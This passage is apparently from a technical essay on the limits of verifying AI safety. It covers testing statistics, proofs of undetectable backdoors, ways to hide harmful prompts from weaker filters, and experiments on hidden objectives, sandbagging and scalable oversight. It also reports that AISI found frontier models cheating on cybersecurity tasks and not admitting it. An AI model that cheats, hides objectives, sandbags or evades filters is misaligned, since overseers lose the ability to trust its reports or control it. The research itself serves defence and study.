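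The wait is still long when testers fix bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six programs to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission and estimated that finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

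Another approach is to have three teams write the same program and take the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence predicts, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

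Using tests to show that versions fail independently leads back to the original problem. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Two independent versions would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate might be 10⁻⁷. Even at that higher rate, a century of testing has only about an 8% chance of catching a joint failure. Testing will probably show no joint failures in either case, although the rates differ by a factor of a thousand.

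Computing has since become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that engineers could now simulate very long periods of testing. They thought this moved the doubt to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and the program that judges the outputs is correct. Running more copies of the test doesn't help with a mistake they all share, such as a judging program that accepts a certain wrong output.

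They also objected when readers attributed fixed numerical limits to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant to show how much evidence each claim needs, and called it absurd to suppose the same limits apply to every system. Under the r(b) scheme, showing that failures are rare is a tunable parameter as long as the tests are representative and the judging is correct. The 10⁻⁹ requirement was out of reach because nobody could do enough testing.

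### A million prompts and a billion requests

Suppose a company tests an AI model on a million prompts drawn at random from real use and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million. If users send the model a billion requests a day, this result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day.

To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company needs three billion clean tests, equal to three days of use. For one failure a year it needs about 1.1 trillion, or three years of use. If the company changes the model to fix a fault, the earlier tests no longer count in full, because the change may have introduced new faults.

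Copies of a model are easier to run in parallel than flight computers, so generating three billion answers may be affordable. Judging them is harder. If the grader misses one failure in ten at random, the company needs only about 11% more tests. But if the grader misses a whole type of failure, such as plausible but dangerous medical doses, no number of tests can put an upper bound on how often that type occurs.

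The 3/n rule also requires the test prompts to resemble real ones. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it on very little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose one type of prompt makes up one in ten million test prompts but a fifth of real ones, and a model either always fails on that type or never does. A million test prompts have a 90% chance of including none of that type. If they include none, the tester can't tell whether the real failure rate is 0 or 20%, and a guess of 10% is off by 10 percentage points either way. Srivastava proves that, with these figures, every estimation method has a worst-case average error of at least 4.5 points.

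Testers can do better by choosing prompts deliberately. Srivastava's separate theorem covers testers who choose each prompt freely, but with these figures it guarantees an error of only about two in a hundred million. The proof places the dangerous prompts at random, so on average they make up the same tiny share of real use as of the tests. Srivastava has to add a cryptographic assumption to prove a large error for these testers.

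Srivastava concludes that white-box access removes the barrier. In the proof, a probe examines the model's internal activity and flags prompts of the dangerous type in a sample of real prompts. But the proof uses the test prompts to estimate how often the model fails on that type, and they may contain no examples of it. The sample of real prompts is more useful than the probe. If someone can grade the model's answers to about 740 of them, a tester with only black-box access can estimate the real failure rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

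### Agarwal's second trilemma

The second version of Agarwal's trilemma, from May 2026, replaces generality with completeness. It relies on two barriers. The semantic barrier is the computing time needed to check a network on every input, which the hardness proofs for neural networks already cover. The statistical barrier is an indistinguishability argument.

According to Agarwal, the semantic barrier shows that no sound and complete verifier is tractable, and the statistical barrier shows that no sound and tractable verifier is complete. These conclusions are logically equivalent, since both rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and tractable. Either barrier alone would establish the trilemma, so each needs checking separately.

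Agarwal illustrates the statistical barrier with a system whose behaviour depends on a single threshold. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers unless a test input falls between those values, yet only one of them has the required property. Agarwal proves that a sound verifier that makes n queries without using randomness has a miss rate of at least 1/(2(n + 1)) for the worst-case threshold.

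The bound probably has this form because of the gaps between queries. If inputs run from 0 to 1, n queries leave n + 1 gaps, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. A verifier that must never approve wrongly can't vouch for inputs inside that gap. The bound falls as the number of queries grows, from 5% for nine queries to 0.05% for 999. A tester who chooses each query after seeing the previous answer can locate a threshold much more precisely, because each answer can halve the range that contains it. Ten such queries narrow it to less than a thousandth of the original range.

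White-box access makes the queries unnecessary. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input, and the threshold is part of the system. The verifier can read the threshold and compare it with the permitted value, which is sound, complete and very fast. The statistical barrier therefore applies only to verifiers with black-box access, a restriction the definition doesn't impose. In the first version, Agarwal argues that a polynomial running time allows only finitely many evaluations, but this doesn't limit a verifier that analyses the weights, as with Gumbau Mezquita's finite tests.

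Agarwal used a verifier of this kind on a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used range-tracking, the simplest of the bound methods for neural networks, to compute a guaranteed minimum output for each of ten nested squares within that region. It certified squares covering up to 49% of the region. Results for squares covering 64% or more were inconclusive, and the guaranteed minimum for the whole region was only 0.0002.

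Agarwal takes this to confirm that a sound and tractable verifier has to give up completeness. But the trained network scored only 95% on a grid of test points. If any of its errors lie in the region, the network lacks the property and the verifier should not certify the whole region.

A complete verifier could determine whether range-tracking failed to prove a true property or correctly withheld approval from a faulty network. Each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the network is a linear formula, so its lowest value is at a corner. The verifier would therefore only need to check all the corners.

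Agarwal's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the statistical barrier, is that anyone making a safety claim should specify which of the three properties they have given up and what the remaining guarantee covers and leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure for OpenAI's internal test set but points out that it doesn't bound behaviour outside that set.

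### Detecting text written by AI

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether any program could reliably distinguish AI-written text from human writing. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would become harder as models improved. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

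Let TV be the distance between the two sources of text. A detector that flags a share x of human texts can flag at most a share x + TV of AI texts. Plotting that maximum against x, with a ceiling of 1, and taking the area underneath gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the distance is 0.1, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. At that distance, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts catches at most 11% of AI texts. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a distance of more than about 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models would imitate human writing more closely, and the distance they estimated in their experiments shrank as models advanced.

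Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector may have more than one text to examine. If n independent texts all come from the same source, the relevant distance is between collections of n texts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the two sources are identical.

Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human texts, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance between the AI and human distributions is then 0.1 for a single text. Among 100 texts from one author, the phrase appears in about 55 if the author is a machine and about 45 if the author is human. Classifying authors by this count gives an AUROC of about 0.92. With roughly 320 texts per author, a detector can identify 90% of machine authors while misclassifying 1% of human authors.

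Both theorems are correct, but they concern different questions. The distance limits what a teacher can tell from one essay, while a platform that can examine hundreds of posts from one account can treat the failure rate as a tunable parameter. But the number of texts needed rises quickly as models improve, because it grows with the inverse square of the shrinking distance. At a distance of 0.01, the detector in the example would need more than 32,000 texts.

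The reply also has practical limits. The best detector in the proof compares the exact probabilities of the texts under the human and machine sources, and nobody knows those probabilities for human writing. The texts must also all come from one source, so an account that mixes human and machine writing is harder to classify.

Later surveys presented the two results together. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) includes the argument that the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues may be too pessimistic for practical detection. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also covers watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output. A watermark relaxes the limit on detection by increasing the distance between AI and human text. But if paraphrasing brings the output close enough to human writing, the detector must either miss many of the paraphrases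 or flag more human texts.

### Gates for self-improving systems

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two kinds of gate for systems that change their own parameters. A classifier gate summarises each proposed change as a set of features and uses them to judge whether the change looks safe. A verifier gate, like the proof-checking gate that Gumbau Mezquita discusses, accepts only changes that come with a proof of safety. Scrivens wants total risk to stay bounded while the system keeps accepting improvements indefinitely.

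Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in their features, so that any set of feature values that safe changes produce with positive probability can also come from unsafe ones. Under this assumption, a classifier gate that accepts no unsafe changes must reject essentially everything. If the permitted risk at step n falls in proportion to 1/nᵖ, with p above 1, the expected number of accepted improvements is finite, however many steps the system takes.

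The limit also matters over a fixed number of steps. Suppose each change receives a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. Over a million steps, Scrivens allows a total risk of one, which means accepting one in a million unsafe changes. A classifier this strict accepts only about 87 of a million safe changes, while a verifier that can prove half of the safe changes safe accepts 500,000. In three physical systems, Scrivens found separations below 0.1 standard deviations. At a separation of 0.1, the same calculation shows the classifier accepting fewer than two safe changes in a million.

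Scrivens's simplest verifier starts from a set of parameters that someone has already checked. Suppose a robot with those parameters stays at least two metres from every obstacle, and moving the parameters by one unit shifts its path by at most four metres. Any change of less than half a unit is then safe, so the verifier accepts it without simulating the robot again.

This gate also gives a yes-or-no answer, and one could call it a classifier whose only feature is distance from the checked point. The impossibility result doesn't apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe changes, so the required overlap is missing. The gates therefore differ mainly in the evidence they use, and the result limits a method. A classifier gate could also avoid this limit by using features that separate some safe changes from all unsafe ones.

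Scrivens tested the ball method on GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A change counted as safe if it didn't double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it, which the gate would have refused. The guarantee also depends on a limit on how fast perplexity can change, which Scrivens estimated from samples and then multiplied by five for safety. Without a proof of that limit, the 50 safe results rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

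The result has other exceptions. If the permitted risk falls more slowly, a classifier gate can in principle meet both of Scrivens's conditions, though it still accepts far fewer changes than the verifier over any long period. A classifier may also be good enough for a short run, and the theorem may not cover parameters that take only a limited set of values. The verifier's advantage is the number of changes it accepts, which doesn't measure how much the system improves. The system can move beyond the ball only if the ball is re-centred on a new checked point.

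## Limits that rest on unproved assumptions

Turing's proof that halting is undecidable doesn't rely on unproved assumptions, so no later discovery in mathematics can overturn it. But the proof that no polynomial-time checker can handle every ReLU network assumes P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Several other limits on AI verification rely on even stronger assumptions. Proving or disproving one of these assumptions, even in work unrelated to verification, could confirm or remove the limit that relies on it.

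### Ranking limits by what they assume

This ranking concerns only the unproved mathematics that an impossibility result needs, not its assumptions about the goal or the model.

| What the proof needs | Examples | What could change its status |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | The halting problem, Rice's theorem, consensus with unlimited delays | Only an error in the proof |
| P ≠ NP | Checking ReLU networks | A proof that P = NP would overturn it, and a proof that P ≠ NP would make it unconditional |
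| A cryptographic hardness assumption | Undetectable backdoors, filters weaker than the model they guard | A fast algorithm for one particular problem |
| Another conjecture | Until October 2026, the best known limit on approximating Max-Cut, a problem about dividing networks | A proof or disproof of the conjecture |

A cryptographic hardness assumption is a claim that no polynomial-time program can solve a particular problem, usually on randomly drawn cases. A familiar example is factoring the product of two large primes. Such assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time program could factor large numbers, so a proof that factoring is hard would also prove P ≠ NP. But factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

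The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how a limit can lose part of its support. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi helped to propose in 1999 that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, even with only three variables in each clause. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with a subexponential-time algorithm. A running time of 2^√n, for example, is subexponential. It grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ but still outgrows every polynomial.

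Under the hypothesis, the translation from formulas to ReLU networks also implied that checking the hardest networks takes time exponential in their size. Work on formulas has since invalidated that argument, without any advance in checking networks. P ≠ NP still rules out a polynomial-time checker, but a subexponential one could still exist.

If an assumption turns out to be false, a proof that relies on it no longer establishes a limit, but the task may still be hard for reasons nobody has proved.

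### The precedent of program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is unintelligible. A company might use one to sell software without revealing how it works. Obfuscation could make white-box access little more useful to verifiers than black-box access.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues studied the strongest natural definition, called virtual black-box obfuscation. It requires that anything people can efficiently learn from the obfuscated text, they could also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for every program. The core of the proof uses two programs that share two long random secrets, a and b:

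1. Program C returns b if its input is a, and otherwise returns 0.
2. Program D takes the text of another program, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the answer is b.
3. Anyone who holds both texts, however scrambled, can give C's text to D and get 1.
4. Someone with only black-box access has no text to give D and no realistic chance of guessing a. To that person, C looks like a program that always returns 0.

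The text therefore reveals something that black-box access does not. Barak and colleagues then merged C and D into a single program. Their theorem needs no unproved assumption, and it has the stronger order of quantifiers, since one family of programs defeats every obfuscator. But the family is contrived. Under certain assumptions, cryptographers later met the strong definition for simpler programs, such as one that checks a password.

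The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013, but its security depended on new and little-tested assumptions, and other researchers broke several schemes of this type. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction whose security rests on four well-studied assumptions. The construction is far too slow for ordinary use, and nobody has proved the four assumptions.

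Virtual black-box obfuscation of every program remains impossible. The 2001 theorem applies only to that definition of obfuscation, but the 12 years without a construction would have seemed to confirm a broader reading, that obfuscation in general was hopeless.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Suppose a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. Testing the classifier's accuracy on past applications would not reveal the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main theorems about whether the bank could find it some other way.

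The first theorem covers black-box access and assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, and most of cryptography needs them. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart, and no polynomial-time tester with black-box access can tell the resulting classifiers from honestly trained ones. Even a tester who reads the code cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. But that tester may notice the added mechanism, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide in this version.

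In the second theorem, the tester has full white-box access, including the weights and the training data. The theorem covers one training method, random Fourier features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer of cosine units. The method draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. The dishonest company follows this procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the task is to find a point other than the origin that is nearly as close to the origin as possible. If no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every lattice, no polynomial-time tester can distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one.

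A similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer assumes instead that the planted clique problem is hard. The problem is to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

A tester with unlimited computing time could find the backdoors, so under the r(b) scheme all of these results are conditional computational barriers.

The white-box theorem also affects tools that certify a network's stability under small changes to its input. A sound tool never certifies a backdoored network against changes of the size the backdoor uses. For the training methods the theorem covers, a polynomial-time tool cannot distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, so a sound tool of this kind must almost always fail to certify the honest network too. But when a sound tool such as α,β-CROWN proves that a classifier's answer is stable within some distance of a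 particular image, no backdoor can change the answer within that distance, whoever trained the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Developers normally go on to train every layer of a network by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, and whether the white-box backdoors would survive that is an open question. The black-box backdoors can survive it, because any network can be converted into a slightly deeper one that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. The white-box backdoors are also activated by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can work out the key.

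Goldwasser and colleagues also considered hiding the black-box mechanism by obfuscation. They concluded that indistinguishability obfuscation alone is too weak, probably because its guarantee covers only pairs of programs that give the same output on every input, whereas a backdoored classifier and a clean one differ on some inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. In the white-box theorem, the company tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank could supply those numbers and demand a proof that the company used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The bank must also know exactly which procedure it wants, so this does not work for a client who hired the company for its expertise.

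Goldwasser and colleagues analyse another defence that works after training. The bank adds random noise to several copies of an application, runs the classifier on each, and averages the outputs. Small changes to the application then have little effect on the average, however malicious the classifier is. The average also stays accurate if similar applications usually have the same correct answer. But adding more noise makes the average less accurate, and the defence fails against a company that knows how much noise to expect and can change applications by more than that without anyone noticing.

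*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user with only black-box access to a model can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor. The methods rely on the structure of the correct answers and assume nothing about the model. They build on random self-reducibility, an older idea in which the answer for one input can be calculated from the answers for random inputs.

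For example, suppose the correct label of a number x between 0 and 100 is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. To find the label of 20, the user draws a random number, say 57, and asks the model for the labels of 57 and 20 + 57 = 77. The correct answers are 70 and 29. Subtracting gives 29 − 70 = −41, and adding 101 gives 60, which is 3 × 20. The user needs to know that there is a fixed multiplier, but not that it is 3. Each query by itself is a random number, so an attacker who chose the original input can't influence what the model receives. If the model is wrong on 1% of numbers, the final answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, for every x.

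Few practical tasks have this structure. For example, no known equation connects the right decision on one loan to the right decisions on randomly chosen others.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies often put a filter in front of a language model to block prompts that would lead to harmful answers. The filter is usually much smaller than the model because a larger one would add too much to the cost of each answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can make the filter fail.

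Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors. The version in the proof relies on repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes, and repeats this t times. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, which needs only a few thousand multiplications for a puzzle with a trillion squarings and primes of the size that encryption uses. The proof assumes that anyone who doesn't know the primes must do the squarings one after another.

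By the theorem, if this assumption holds, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output. If a filter runs significantly faster than the model, it cannot tell these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The filter's developers may query the model while building the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights when in use.

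The theorem therefore shows that some models, but not necessarily all, defeat every weak filter. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof is contrived, since it looks for hidden instructions and carries them out. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. That is a good reason for caution with a model from an untrusted supplier. For a company's own model, only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces a model that can read messages its filter can't.

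Other versions of the theorem need weaker assumptions but give the attacker more help. If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, the theorem only needs one-way functions to exist, and it covers every polynomial-time filter, including those slower than the model. If the key is as long as the harmful prompt, the user can hide one such prompt without any unproved assumption. If the model instead has a public key, which the filter also knows, the theorem assumes that public-key encryption is possible.

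A separate theorem, which also assumes time-lock puzzles, limits filters on the model's answers. For every harmless model, there is a standard of harm and a second model, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful by that standard but cannot be distinguished from the first model's by any polynomial-time filter. The standard of harm is chosen for the argument, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the difficult case is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

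Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which goes further than the theorems. The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. They answer that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, but a company might trust a slow program to judge prompts without wanting it to answer them. The theorem also requires the filter to pass nearly all innocent prompts, and those prompts to be varied, so it doesn't cover a bank chatbot that accepts only 50 fixed questions.

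A filter could also paraphrase every prompt, which might destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails too if the attacker has a watermark that survives the permitted rewriting. They add that fully provable watermarks are beyond the current state of the art, so this limit depends on a tool that may not exist.

### The Unique Games Conjecture becomes a theorem

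In the Max-Cut problem, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that, on any network, cuts at least 0.878 of the maximum on average over its random choices. If the best division cuts 1,000 links, theirs cuts an average of at least 878. In the same decade Johan Håstad showed that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum, or about 941 links in this example. Nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee a fraction between these two.

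Subhash Khot offered an answer in 2002 with his Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, in which each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. Khot conjectured that, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the constraints can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can (and likewise for percentages even closer to 100 and 0). Khot and three colleagues later proved that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 0.878 for Max-Cut is NP-hard. Aaronson explained in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that the conjecture had similar consequences for dozens of other problems, but that there was no firm consensus on whether it was true.

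On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, found by AI, together with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The limit of 0.878 now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. For a team that had spent years trying to reach 0.9, the proof would have changed the most likely explanation for its failure, even though the team's results stayed the same.

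A second limit had already moved in the same direction. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) lists among OpenAI's summer results a proof that the closest vector problem, finding the lattice point nearest to a given point, is hard even to approximate. The proof doesn't rely on a conjecture like Khot's. It doesn't give lattice cryptography the same support, because cryptography needs much rougher approximations to be hard as well, and there are strong reasons to think that those are not NP-hard.

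### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased Claude model found. One paper weakens an assumption behind two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster.

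The underlying problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to recover secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the new quantum algorithm solves some structured variants, called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n = 1,024, n raised to the power log₂ n is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

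The algorithm's advantage appears only at enormous sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, judged that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack becomes more effective as the individual blocks of a structured lattice get larger, but both standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks instead. The group expects others to improve the attack soon. IT-Administrator also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and build on the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so disproving one conjecture has already weakened another assumption.

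NIST reviewed the research and on 3 December reaffirmed its confidence in its standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. It urged organisations to adopt them faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on security but doesn't set these standards, also recommended continuing the move. But Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

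### Whether the backdoor theorems survive

The backdoor theorems appear to be intact, judging by their assumptions. The black-box theorem needs only one-way functions, which an attacker could build from many problems unrelated to lattices. The white-box theorem for cosine networks uses lattices, but its assumption is about arbitrary lattices, not ones with the algebraic structure that the new algorithm exploits. The white-box theorem for ReLU networks doesn't use lattices.

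Even a theorem that relied on Ring-LWE would have held as stated if it ruled out only polynomial-time tests, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm doesn't contradict that. The theorem would have been less of an obstacle in practice, though, since testers would have had a slow method instead of a hopeless one. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes the similar point that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break an encryption scheme built on it.

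Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper and the 2024 paper on removing backdoors, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. Vaikuntanathan also said that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make it more trustworthy. The same reasoning applies to the verification limits that depend on cryptography, because an assumption that has survived serious attack supports a limit better than one that few people have tested.

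The filtering theorem is more exposed, because a large quantum computer could factor the product of the two primes and take the shortcut through the time-lock puzzle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a 23 November 2026 paper that used AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on such products more efficient. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles that rely on a version of LWE instead and may resist quantum computers. Anthropic's algorithm would threaten those puzzles only if that version were one of the structured versions.

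On 2 December three US agencies acknowledged that AI companies had made discoveries with implications for cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate or widespread threat. Zvi notes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that these discoveries are separate from the lattice papers and that the companies have not published them. Until they do, outsiders cannot check whether the discoveries undermine the assumptions behind any limit on verification.

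## Experiments that measure whether failures shrink with effort

No theorem covers most of the failures that worry AI developers. Nobody has proved how often a language model must cheat on a task, or how long its safeguards can withstand an expert. For these failures, researchers have to measure r(b), the residual failure rate at each budget, and judge whether it will fall to the required level.

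### Reading an effort curve

The experimenter picks one resource, such as test queries or hours of expert work, increases it in steps, and records the failure rate at each step. The property, the systems and the grading must stay the same throughout. Agarwal's experiment with nested squares instead varied the size of the region to certify and kept the effort constant.

One result at the required level is enough to show that the failure wasn't a structural limit under the experiment's conditions. Poor results never prove that it was, and even steady improvement can be misleading. For example, failure rates of 20/√b per cent and 1 + 19/b^0.6 per cent both start at 20% when effort b is 1 and fall as b grows, but the first approaches zero while the second never drops below 1%.

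| Budget b | Curve without a floor | Curve with a floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

If a team runs 1,000 test cases at each budget, a measured rate near 2% typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points by chance, so a team that stopped at a budget of 100 could not tell which curve its failure rate was following. Smooth extrapolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

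A plateau can have causes other than a structural limit. The method being tested may have reached its own limit, or the grading may contain errors. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system appears to fail 2% of the time. A plateau is much better evidence of a structural limit when a theorem predicts its height, as with the tester who must guess between swapped neurons and is wrong half the time.

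The experimenter may also have varied the wrong resource. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). It counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or went outside the task to reach the goal. All five models cheated, and the stronger ones were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so these models show no clear trend. AISI thinks cheating depends more on how developers train and align a model than on its ability. If so, better training could reduce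 cheating even though greater ability did not.

If one method fails far less often than another on the same budget, the weaker method's plateau is due to the method itself rather than a structural limit, as when Freivalds' check outperforms spot-checking. If every known method stops improving at the same failure rate, a structural limit becomes more plausible, but the methods may all share a weakness.

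### Teams with different access

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment that varied auditors' access. They gave a language model a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Some of the training documents described invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model exploited even flaws that it had read about but never practised exploiting.

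Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

The result suggests that access can matter more than effort, but four teams is a small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail and access made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with limited access. The successful teams also had documents describing the flaws, which might not exist for an objective that arose by accident. One team's failure also doesn't establish that black-box access has a failure rate that effort can't reduce, since more time or better prompts might have been enough.

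White-box access doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests. One group of researchers trained some models to underperform, and a second group tried to identify them. Even methods that examined the models' internals weren't reliable. Retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

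### Oversight across a gap in ability

Some developers hope to supervise strong AI systems with weaker ones that they trust. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this succeeds as the gap in ability grows. It measures ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

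Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion. In Debate, a simple form of Irving, Christiano and Amodei's proposal, a language model judges between two answers. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for sabotage hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, while another model narrates the events. Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, then fitted lines relating those ratings to general ability.

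| Game | Estimated success of oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's true advantage is under two points. It looks far better than the others because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

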